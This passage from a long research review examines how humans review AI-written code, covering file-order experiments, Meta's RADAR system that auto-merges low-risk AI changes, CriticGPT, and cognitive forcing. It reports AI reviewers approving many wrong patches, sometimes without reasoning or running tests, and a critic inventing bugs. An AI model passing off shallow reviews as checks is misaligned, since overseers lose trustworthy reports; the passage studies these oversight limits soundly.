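| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

Moving the discount error from the first file to the last cut its detection rate by 25 percentage points, or about 41% of its original value. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64% lower odds. The odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who did not, and they fell from 34/22 = 1.55 to 18/32 = 0.56. These results apply only to this defect, but later papers sometimes quote the 64% as if it were a difference in the probability of finding any bug.

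For the missing `break`, the difference was 9 points in the same direction, which could be chance. A sample of 106 people is too small to rule out a modest effect of position on this kind of defect. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two defects take different amounts of effort to find. To notice the discount error, a reviewer must compare the condition in the code with the documentation. A missing `break` is a familiar pattern, and one participant who found it checks every `switch` for `break` statements out of habit. If this explanation is right, tired or hurried reviewers still recognise patterns but stop comparing code with its specification. However, the experiment had only one defect of each kind, so some other difference between the two could be responsible.

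The review tool also recorded which files were on the screen. The first file was visible for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09 (p = 0.002), and the difference was significant in both groups. People may not have been reading a file while it was visible, but the recordings are consistent with attention declining towards the end.

Real reviews show a similar pattern. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub, of which 26,685 had at least one comment from a human reviewer. Files further down the list tended to receive fewer comments. The correlation was weak (−0.20), but it remained after the researchers controlled for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file contained tests. Later files could also have received fewer comments because they had fewer problems.

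### Two studies of alphabetical order

Two 2026 papers by the same team report separate studies of file order. The first, *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), was presented at a conference in April. It surveyed 1,355 developers, recruited mainly through 182 open-source projects. When reviewing several files, 42.4% followed alphabetical order. Others began with the most important code, grouped related files or used another method. Only 10.2% of those who gave an opinion considered alphabetical order optimal.

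In the survey, 63.9% of respondents were concerned or unsure about whether file order affects their ability to find bugs. Most of them answered "maybe". Only about 8% answered "yes", whether or not they followed the alphabetical order. Reviewers may also misjudge the effect of file order, as most participants in the 2022 experiment did.

The second study, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, September 2026), looked for consequences of file order in the records of 330,343 pull requests with more than one file, again from 182 projects. It labelled a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to modify the file did so in a commit whose message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error". By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position had missed bugs.

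This is much weaker evidence than the experiment. The correlation between position and missed bugs was 0.022, close to zero and statistically significant only because the dataset is enormous. The label is also crude, because it applied to 57% of all the files and the later fix may have been unrelated to the change that reviewers had approved. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so comparing the first position with the thirtieth partly compares small pull requests with large ones.

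In the same records, comments were again a poor measure of thoroughness. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that a given file received a comment fell by 8.7%. But among pull requests of similar size, files with a supposed missed bug had 17% higher odds of receiving a comment. Reviewers may have recognised that these files were difficult and still missed the bug, or they may have commented on something else.

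Neither study tested a different file order on reviewers. The survey records which orders developers say they prefer, such as grouping files that depend on one another, and the analysis of project records covers pull requests that reviewers saw in the usual order. Together, they give reasons to test other orders but no evidence that any of them would help reviewers find more defects.

### Reading the tests first

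In *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Spadini and colleagues tried a different order, having developers review the changed tests before the production code, the part of the program that users run. These reviewers found the same proportion of defects in the production code as those who read it first, and more defects in the tests. However, they reported fewer problems that would make the production code hard to understand or modify later.

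Putting the tests first seems to have shifted part of the reviewers' attention to the tests rather than increased it overall. This may be worthwhile for a team that neglects its tests, because defective tests can let other defects through. Defective tests matter more when a coding agent writes both the code and the tests meant to check it.

### Attention taken from the rest of the change

Any method that draws attention to one place may take it away from another. In the experiment on token highlights, some programmers assumed that code without a highlight was correct, and a low risk score could reassure reviewers in the same way. The Gherald experiment could have tested this, since each participant reviewed two defective changes with different defect densities, and Gherald rated the denser one as riskier. But Yu and colleagues report detection only for each set of three changes as a whole.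 The published averages imply that the three participants who found every known defect in their set all had Gherald. The display therefore did not prevent them from finding the defect in the lower-risk change, but three people are far too few to show that it doesn't make reviewers miss such defects.

The clearest loss is the discount error, which far fewer reviewers found when it came last. Some file has to come last, so reordering helps only if reviewers find more additional defects at the top than they miss at the bottom. That may have happened in the experiment. The 56 people who saw the discount error first found 58 defects, about 1.04 each, while the 50 who saw the missing `break` first found 44, or 0.88 each. Fregnan and colleagues did not test this difference, but it suggests putting the files that need the most careful reasoning first and those with familiar patterns later, if a tool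 can identify them.

Researchers have also tested whether attention to one defect makes reviewers miss others, and have not found that it does. Of the 52 people who found the discount error, 26 (50%) also found the missing `break`, compared with 24 of the 54 (44%) who missed the discount error. Fregnan and colleagues also describe another experiment by Spadini's team, which tested whether a review comment about one type of bug would make reviewers overlook other types. It did not, and the comment instead reminded people of bugs they did not usually look for. Pointing reviewers to one problem therefore need not distract them from others, at least when the pointer is correct.

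### Using risk scores to skip human review

With Gherald, a person still reads every change. Meta also uses risk scores to decide which changes nobody needs to read. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). Changes per developer at the company had risen by 51% in a year, and the authors attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

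RADAR uses the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model that ranks changes by how likely they are to cause harm, mainly incidents in Meta's live services. An AI-generated change can skip human review only if it passes three checks. First, fixed rules exclude certain code, such as code subject to financial reporting requirements. Second, the risk score must fall below a threshold, which by default admits the safest 20% of changes, or the safest 50% for approved sets of instructions with a good record. Third, a language model reviews the code and must rate its confidence that the code is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher, with no sign of risk. Changes that pass go into the codebase after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

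By default, human-written changes must rank among the safest 5%. If a change passes, its author can merge it immediately and have someone review it afterwards. A stricter check can remove the need for that review too. Some fully specified, mechanical edits skip both the risk score and the language model because Meta has approved the transformation itself in advance.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reversed the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate of other changes, and the reviewed changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. Adams and colleagues present these figures as observations from a rollout. The figures do not show that RADAR reviews as well as a person, because the system selects changes that look safe, and those should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. A fair test would randomly send some of the changes that passed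 RADAR's checks to human reviewers.

The authors distinguish between using a risk model for information and using it for action. The difference matters when the score is wrong. If Gherald gives a defective change a low risk score, the reviewer may read it less carefully but could still find the defect. If a defective change passes all of RADAR's checks, it may enter the codebase without anyone reading it.

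A score can also be useful for directing reviewers' attention without being reliable enough to justify skipping review. Adams and colleagues give the example of a model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is six times as likely as the average change to cause an incident, which would greatly help a reviewer decide where to spend time. But the remaining 90% contain 40% of the harmful changes, and their risk is 44% of the average (0.4/0.9). That makes the score a poor basis for skipping review, which is one reason to set stricter thresholds and add further checks.

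Meta says it aims to free reviewers for the changes that most need human judgement. Adams and colleagues report that the median time in review was 35% lower for changes handled by RADAR than for those reviewed by humans. They did not measure whether reviewers then read the remaining changes more thoroughly or found more defects in them.

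## Review comments and patches written by a second model

A language model that reads a change before the human reviewer can describe a suspected defect and write a correction, whereas risk scores and file order only show where to look. Judging a specific claim is usually easier than searching a whole diff, but a reviewer who starts with a list of problems may not look for others.

### Starting from a finished review

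*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 programmers who averaged 11.4 years of programming experience. Twenty-eight were working developers, and one was a former developer in graduate school. The study used six small programs, including a maze generator, a stopwatch and a to-do list. Each had a Java and a Python version, and the versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines. Most of the code came from public collections of human-written programs. Participants read whole programs instead of diffs, and they could run the code and its tests.

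The researchers planted 48 problems in the 12 versions. Earlier research had found that about three quarters of the problems reviewers report make code harder to maintain without making it behave wrongly, and the researchers aimed for a similar mix. Their percentages imply 34 maintenance problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and 14 functional defects. The share of planted problems that reviewers found therefore only partly measures how well they catch bugs.

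Each participant was asked to review three programs under different conditions. For one program, they had no help. For another, they received a review by GPT-4, which the researchers had simply asked for a detailed code review. For the third, they received a review that pointed out every planted problem and nothing else. To simulate a perfect AI reviewer, the researchers wrote this review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants it was automatically generated. Participants could keep, edit or delete the supplied comments and add their own. The analysis covers 24 reviews per condition, spread over the same programs.

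| Result | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review with every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (typical review) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems of any kind reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Supplied problems kept (mean) | – | 7.1 of 8.8 | 4.0 of 4.0 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Professional developers who started from these reviews reached a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. If they had added half of the problems GPT-4 missed, the total would have been about 71% (0.42 + 0.5 × 0.58). This is an optimistic estimate of what the combination could have achieved, because the problems GPT-4 missed were probably harder for people too.

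The experiment was too small to rule out an effect in either direction. After adjusting for the program, the type of problem and the reviewer's experience, Tufano and colleagues estimated almost identical odds of finding a planted problem with and without GPT-4's review. Based on the standard error, the 95% interval for the odds with the review runs from about half to twice the odds without it. The researchers acknowledge that the study may have had too few participants and call for replications.

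GPT-4's review led people to report more problems, but mostly minor ones. Two developers from outside the experiment rated severity from 1 (no need to fix before approval) to 3 (must be fixed). The planted problems averaged 2.2, the other problems that people found on their own 1.8, and the other problems in GPT-4's reviews 1.6. The raters agreed only moderately, though they rarely gave opposite ratings. In one comment that both raters considered minor, GPT-4 called the logic sound and suggested adding explanatory comments. GPT-4 missed a planted bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user asked for hexadecimal (base 16). The paper gives no false alarm rate, so readers cannot calculate sensitivity.

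None of the differences in time or confidence was statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. Still, there is no sign that the AI reviews saved time, even when every supplied comment was correct. People had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code.

### Where reviewers looked

Participants commented on 484 different lines in total when they worked alone, 371 when they had GPT-4's review, and 407 when they had the review that listed every planted problem. Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers concentrated on the places the AI had pointed out and neglected the rest.

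The line counts are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Everyone who reviewed a program in the same condition received the same comments and kept most of them, so their reviews were bound to overlap. The counts also show only where people commented, and people may have read other lines without commenting. Better evidence is that participants found few planted problems beyond the 42% they had been given. Spadini's team did not find that reviewers neglected other bugs when they started with a comment about one type of bug, perhaps because a single comment looks less like a finished review.

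### Training a critic on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find errors in code. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on ratings from paid contractors, so mistakes they overlook can skew the training. The researchers built CriticGPT from the same GPT-4 family as ChatGPT to help the contractors notice more mistakes.

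Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, so that the bugs would not be too easy to find. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model would score highly.

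CriticGPT was tested on new bugs inserted on purpose and on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. The natural bugs are more realistic but also easier for people, since a contractor had already caught each of them once. The contractors who reviewed code for the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. In the joint condition, they started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them.

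On inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught many more than the contractors, and raters preferred critiques written by a model to those written by people more than 80% of the time. The results for natural bugs include the joint critiques:

| Natural bugs | Contractors alone | CriticGPT alone | Contractors with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques that omitted no clear, severe problem | Fewest | More | About as many as CriticGPT alone |
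| Critiques with invented bugs or trivial complaints | Fewest | Most | In between |
| Preferred to a contractor's critique | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |

CriticGPT helped OpenAI's contractors report more real problems, whereas GPT-4's reviews had not helped the developers in the other experiment. This is probably because CriticGPT found more bugs than the contractors did, while GPT-4 found slightly fewer planted problems than the developers. In both experiments, a person and a model together found about as much as the better of the two did alone. Like the developers, the contractors often kept or deleted the supplied comments but less often added new ones.

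OpenAI's comparison may make the critic look better than it is, because some contractors did not know the Python libraries in the code they reviewed. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that some people could outperform the critic. The code was also short and confined to a single file, unlike a typical pull request from a coding agent.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer and critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. But the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so the difference reflects both the effect of seeing a critique and the selection of more suspicious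 answers.

Another test, in the paper's appendix, measured people's judgement more directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, each with a critique from an early version of the critic. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Because one of the two had to be right, contractors could not do better just by being more suspicious of everything. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect that the bugs were too hard for the critic, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems.

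### Catching more and inventing more

In one example from the paper, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`. Its code only checked whether the path began with those characters, so a file in `/safedir_old` would also pass. CriticGPT caught this security hole. It also complained that the function opened files only for reading and that an error message might reveal sensitive details, but the researchers say it overstated these issues. A reviewer would have to read all of these comments to find the important one.

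McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. To control the balance, they had the critic generate 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

score = r + λn

where r is the reward model's rating, n is the number of code passages that the critique comments on, and λ is a bonus for each passage. A small λ favours short critiques with only the strongest claims. A larger λ lets in weaker claims, some of which turn out to be real bugs. The four settings that the researchers tried gave critiques of about two, three, four and five comments on average, and they used the four-comment setting for their main results.

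Changing λ is much like moving the criterion c, since reports of real and invented bugs rise or fall together. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. No setting of λ achieved this combination. The contractors seldom added comments, so they probably helped mostly by deleting bad ones.

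That work is useful, but it takes time and is different from looking for defects the model missed. A reviewer who believes an invented bug may also "correct" code that was right. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

### A patch attached to every comment

A model can also write the fix after a human reviewer has found a problem. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Meta that reads a reviewer's comment and writes a patch, a small code change meant to resolve it. Once the patch passes automatic checks or a reviewer approves it, the developer who wrote the original change sees it and can accept it with a click.

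Meta tested the tool in two randomized trials, each comparing changes without AI patches to changes with patches from GPT-4o. In the first, which ran from 17 October to 21 November 2024, both the author and the reviewer saw the patch. In the second, which ran from 22 November until shortly before Christmas, reviewers had to expand a collapsed patch to read it.

| Difference from no AI patches | Patch visible to reviewers | Patch collapsed for reviewers |
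|---|---|---|
| Time waiting for or under review | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.42% (p = 0.86) |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the change | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.24% (p = 0.66) |
| Time from publication to closing | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.26% (p = 0.67) |

(The paper's text gives the increase in looking time as 5.5%, not 6.7%.) Reviewers said they felt obliged to check any AI patch before approving the change, and reviews took longer when more patches were displayed. Collapsing the patches removed the measurable slowdown. Authors accepted patches for 10.7% of the comments that called for a code change in the first trial and 10.5% in the second.

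Neither trial measured the quality of the reviews or of the resulting code. Meta monitored review times and whether authors used the patches, but did not count defects that reviewers found or missed. An author may also accept a faulty patch that passes the automatic checks. The paper's closest measure of quality is a separate test on 206 past comments, in which 59% of GPT-4o's patches exactly matched what the human author eventually wrote.

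Maddila and colleagues regard the extra time as an unwanted burden and argue that fixing the code is its author's job. But reviewers spent that time examining AI-written code, which is what most interventions in this field try to encourage. Collapsing the patches saved time, either by removing a useful check, if reviewers were catching bad patches, or by removing wasted effort, if the patches were nearly always fine. Finding out which would require a trial in which some patches contained known defects.

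### Before or after the reviewer's own reading

Because the developers relied on GPT-4's comments, Tufano and colleagues recommended that people review the code themselves before seeing the AI's comments. They expected this to reveal additional problems but not to save time. None of their three conditions tested this order.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an LLM review assistant at the Swedish company WirelessCar. In one, reviewers immediately received a summary of the pull request and a list of possible concerns. In the other, they read the code as usual and could ask the assistant questions. The researchers included the second version partly because highlighted lines might make reviewers miss other problems. Ten employees each reviewed two real company pull requests, one with each version. Four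 of them belonged to the team that owned the code.

Participants generally preferred to have the AI's review at the start, particularly for large or unfamiliar pull requests. They said the assistant helped them understand the changes faster and review more thoroughly, but some worried about false alarms and how far to trust it. The experiment explored preferences and did not measure how many defects people found. It also included no reviews without AI, so its results don't show whether either version improved on ordinary reviewing.

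The preference conflicts with the advice to read the code first. People most want a summary when they do not know the code, which is also when they are least able to notice what the summary leaves out. One compromise would be to describe what the change does immediately but withhold the suspected defects until reviewers have read the code once. None of these three studies of review comments tested this.

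### What AI reviewers missed in 2026

GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models can run code and write their own tests while reviewing. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three such models in November 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5. Each model reviewed the same 90 patches at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

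Coding agents had written all 90 patches to resolve real issues in Django, a Python framework for websites. Every patch passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents. The researchers then applied stricter tests and checked every label, classifying 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Wrong patches like these matter most for human review because they look plausible and the usual tests miss their faults.

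| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 1.13 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 1.65 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 1.69 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 1.18 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 1.11 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 1.39 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.80 |
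| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.49 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 1.18 |

The last column gives d′ calculated from the published counts, which are small, so the values are imprecise. More effort generally helped, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Haiku rejected eight more wrong patches at medium effort than at low effort, but also five more correct ones, so its d′ fell even though its detection rate rose.

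Low effort sometimes made Opus's reviews shallow. At this setting, it accepted 18 patches without any reasoning before its answer, and six of them were wrong. It also ran no tests in 23 of its 90 low-effort reviews.

The study had no human reviewers, so it does not show how people would use these verdicts, but its results allow an estimate of the risk of relying on them. The strict tests reject about one in six of the agents' Django patches that pass the ordinary tests, so about 100 out of 600 such patches would be wrong. At the rates in the table, Opus at high effort would reject about 55 of the wrong patches and 29 of the 500 correct ones. Someone who read only the rejected patches would read 84 and leave 45 wrong ones unread. About 9% of the accepted patches would be wrong, compared with 17% of all 600. With Haiku at medium effort, nearly three quarters of the rejections would be mistaken,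 so people could soon learn to ignore them.

A "pass" from such a reviewer is therefore some evidence that a patch is correct, but not enough to justify a quick approval. Adding a second AI reviewer would still let many wrong patches through. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but 22 of these were the same patches, so both models accepted 21.

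The error rates may make the models look worse than they are. The strict tests derive from Django's official fixes and sometimes check for behaviour that the original issue never mentioned. A language model judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue did not require the tested behaviour. In the nine settings, the models accepted between 35% and 74% of the remaining 23 patches. These rates are still high, but they are based on few patches and on a classification that no person verified.

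Familiarity with the code may also have affected the results. When asked to write the official fixes from the issue descriptions alone, Opus reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the descriptions did not contain, so many of the fixes were probably in its training data. When its review drew on a memorized fix, it accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. It may have approved patches because they resembled the memorized fix, but the difference could also arise if those patches were harder to judge. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product uses an AI reviewer to check code. The researchers registered their plan for Opus in advance, but the results for Sonnet and Haiku are exploratory.

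The review comments may be more useful to a reader than the verdicts. Across the nine settings, 205 of the 495 reviews of wrong patches (41%) rejected the patch, while 257 (52%) named the defect that the strict test checks. Of those 257 reviews, 111 accepted the patch anyway. Language models coded whether each review named the defect, without human validation. In some of these cases, the model may have reasonably decided that the issue did not require the tested behaviour. A human reviewer who knows what the software is for could judge that better, but only by reading the comments on patches that the model accepted.

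## Questions reviewers must answer before they can accept AI output

Reviewers can ignore a highlight, a risk score or a comment from a second model, but they cannot skip a question if the software requires an answer before they continue. Such a question is a form of cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, where a doctor may have to pause before settling on a diagnosis or explicitly rule out an alternative. Researchers have tested cognitive forcing with AI advice on meals, AI-written texts and beginners' programming exercises, but hardly at all with code review.

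### Holding back the AI's advice

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of 199. They dropped 12 people who had seen only designs that the paper does not report, and 49 who had mostly removed ingredients that were not on the plate. The second exclusion took out some of the least careful participants, as also happened in the Gherald experiment.

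Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten options, then chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour from about ten more. Someone who guessed would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1%.

A simulated AI gave advice that was right on three out of four questions. On the others, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing one that had few. Two of the designs showed the advice immediately, with an explanation that gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of four possible replacements. One of these two also showed the AI's confidence level when it was low.

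The three forcing designs used the same explanation but did not show it immediately. In one, participants answered without help, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the last, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

| Mean result | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
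|---|---|---|---|
| *Questions with wrong advice* | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| *All questions* | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made both choices correctly | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% in the choice of what to remove (p = 0.003). For the two choices taken together, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. When the advice was wrong, people in the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

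Over all questions, forcing gave no advantage over showing the advice at once. Since forcing helped people when the advice was wrong, it must have made them do worse when the advice was right. The published averages imply that, on questions with correct advice, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the advice at once and about 67% of the time with forcing.

These figures allow a rough estimate of sensitivity (d′) if rejecting the AI's ingredient counts as reporting a defect. The detection rate rose from 36% to 52% and the false alarm rate from about 28% to 33%, so d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. People apparently became more suspicious of all the advice but also slightly better at telling good advice from bad. Both d′ values are low, and they are only indicative because the calculation pools adjusted averages from many people.

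The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show whether a 30-second delay works as well as making people commit to an answer first. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to use the delay to form their own view. That is plausible for a photograph of a meal, but a reviewer facing a long diff could spend the 30 seconds reading email.

The researchers describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, because participants given wrong advice did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Averaged over the designs, however, the differences in ratings were small. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and willingness to use the system, but these differences were often not significant.

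Buçinca and colleagues also split participants in half by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the upper half, forcing reduced overreliance in the first choice from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, but the drop was not significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think, and warn that it could widen the gap between the two groups.

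The evidence for this is mixed. When the advice was wrong, both halves removed the right ingredient far more often with forcing (29% instead of 8% in the upper half, 26% instead of 9% in the lower), but only the upper half improved significantly on both choices together. The upper half, who enjoyed thinking more, had also followed the bad advice more often to begin with, so they had more overreliance to reduce. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less, while the lower half's ratings did not fall. A team that consulted only the reviewers who most enjoy thinking might therefore reject a design that helped them.

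### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked the questions later, after people had seen the AI's work but before they gave their final verdict. The questions were about the AI's plan, a list of the steps it proposed to follow. Many AI tools now show such plans so that users can check whether the tool has understood their request, but people may accept a plausible plan as uncritically as any other output.

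The experiment ran online in July and August 2025 with 214 people in the UK and the US. They judged plans and drafts that GPT-4o wrote for five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay and a summary of a news article. Three of the plans each contained a deliberate error, which the matching draft repeated. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

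Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were for use, answered their group's questions, rated the plan and draft again, and wrote feedback. One group had to choose a step in the plan and work out what the AI had assumed when it included that step. Another had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third answered both questions, and the control group only clicked "Proceed". The questions had no right or wrong answers, so participants could continue after any reply.

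People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons), but neither group differed significantly from the people who had a "Proceed" button instead of a question.

Another analysis in the paper adjusts for differences between people and tasks, and its results conflict with the averages. As printed, people given the assumption question had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002), although their average accuracy was higher. Feedback in this analysis was also more accurate on the tasks with errors, whereas the averages show the opposite.

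Both contradictions would disappear if the analysis had predicted *inaccurate* feedback. The assumption question would then have more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question, a stronger result than Ghosh and colleagues claim. Unless they clarify how they coded the outcome, the comparison with the control group remains unresolved.

The questions did not measurably increase participants' ratings of overall cognitive load, which were similar in all four groups (p = 0.39). Participants found the assumption question less demanding than both questions together, but rated the pair as more helpful than either question alone. The pair did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other group, so here too participants were poor judges of what helped them.

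Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people as they worked. Five had concentrated on the draft and paid less attention to the plan. The questions prompted people to go back to steps they had not examined and to the source material. One participant noticed that the AI had assumed access to information that the task did not provide. Another complained that the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

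Neither of these experiments used code. Almost anyone can judge whether rice has more carbohydrates than chicken, and a six-step plan for a summary fits on one screen. A reviewer who does not understand a diff may be unable to answer a question about it, no matter how long the software makes them think.

### Seven techniques for students

In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to programming. They worried that students who copy code from a chatbot feel they have learned something when they have not, so they designed seven techniques that make students work with the AI's code before they can use it.

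| Technique | What the student had to do | What some students disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Guided write-over | Type over each line of code while reading explanations | Tedious and repetitive |
| Code puzzle | Put scrambled lines in order and indent them | Tiring, and strict about order where it did not matter |
| Verify and review | Find and fix three or four errors that the AI had inserted on purpose | Confusing, with hints that gave away the answer |
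| Interactive pseudocode | Turn an outline of the solution into working code | Felt like following instructions |
| Explain before usage | Answer three to five questions about parts of the code | Covered fragments, some of them obvious |
| Lead and reveal | Say what the next step must do before its code appears | Had to guess what the AI had in mind |
| Trace and predict | Follow the code as it runs and predict the values of variables | Too many steps and questions |

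In trace-and-predict, the student sees the finished code and a sample input. A display like a debugger moves through the program line by line and shows how the variables change. It stops at difficult points, and the student must predict a variable's value to continue. After a third wrong prediction, the display shows the answer.

Lead-and-reveal starts with the code hidden. Students answer a multiple-choice question about what the solution has to do next, again with up to three attempts. The corresponding line of code then appears with an explanation, and the next question follows. This repeats until the whole program is visible. Students therefore have to think about the problem before they see how the AI solved it.

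The first study had 82 participants from a university course on data structures. The researchers formed eight groups with similar scores on a preliminary test. Seven groups each used one technique, and the eighth saw the code and an explanation but had no required task. After four exercises with AI-generated code, everyone wrote two similar programs without AI.

Students who had used lead-and-reveal scored 58.3 on average on these programs, compared with 31.5 for those with the ordinary display. The code puzzle and trace-and-predict groups both averaged 54.1. None of these differences was statistically significant. The result for lead-and-reveal had a p-value of 0.058, well above the threshold of 0.007 the researchers had set to account for seven comparisons. With only 10 or 11 students per group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit, and the researchers estimated that they would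 need 153 participants.

The second study compared improved versions of the two most promising techniques with the ordinary display. Lead-and-reveal now required short written answers instead of multiple choice, and trace-and-predict also asked students to explain what a section of code was for. Each of the 42 participants used all three displays, on different topics and in varying order. They later filled in missing lines in similar programs without AI.

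| Mean result in the second study | Ordinary display | Lead and reveal | Trace and predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on later tasks without AI | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Minutes with the AI's code | 7.8 | 14.3 | 20.9 |
| Workload rating | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |
| Correlation between confidence and score | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The large advantage of lead-and-reveal disappeared. Its average score was now slightly below that of the ordinary display, and the scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.150). However, lead-and-reveal clearly took longer than the ordinary display (1.8 times as long), as did trace-and-predict (2.7 times as long).

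Kazemitabaar and colleagues nevertheless recommend lead-and-reveal, mainly because students who used it judged their own ability more accurately. After each exercise, students rated how confident they were that they could write or change similar code without AI. These ratings correlated significantly with their later scores only for lead-and-reveal. But all three correlations are weak, and the paper reports no test of whether they differ. With 42 participants, the difference between correlations of 0.26 and 0.16 could easily be due to chance.

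Both studies measured learning, not how many defects people found. The researchers assumed that the AI's solutions were correct, so students had no reason to look for mistakes in them. Verify-and-review came closest to code review because it made students search for errors, but it too was judged by how well they later wrote code by themselves. Students also found it more frustrating than the ordinary display (72.7 against 46.7 on the workload scale), though this difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for seven comparisons.

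The first study also recorded how often students ran the AI's code after finishing the technique. Those with the ordinary display ran it 3.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for trace-and-predict and 1.0 for verify-and-review. The researchers point out that students in the latter two groups had already seen the code run. Still, the pattern suggests that code reviewers who have just passed a compulsory exercise might skip tests they would otherwise have run.

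### How well people know code they had an AI write

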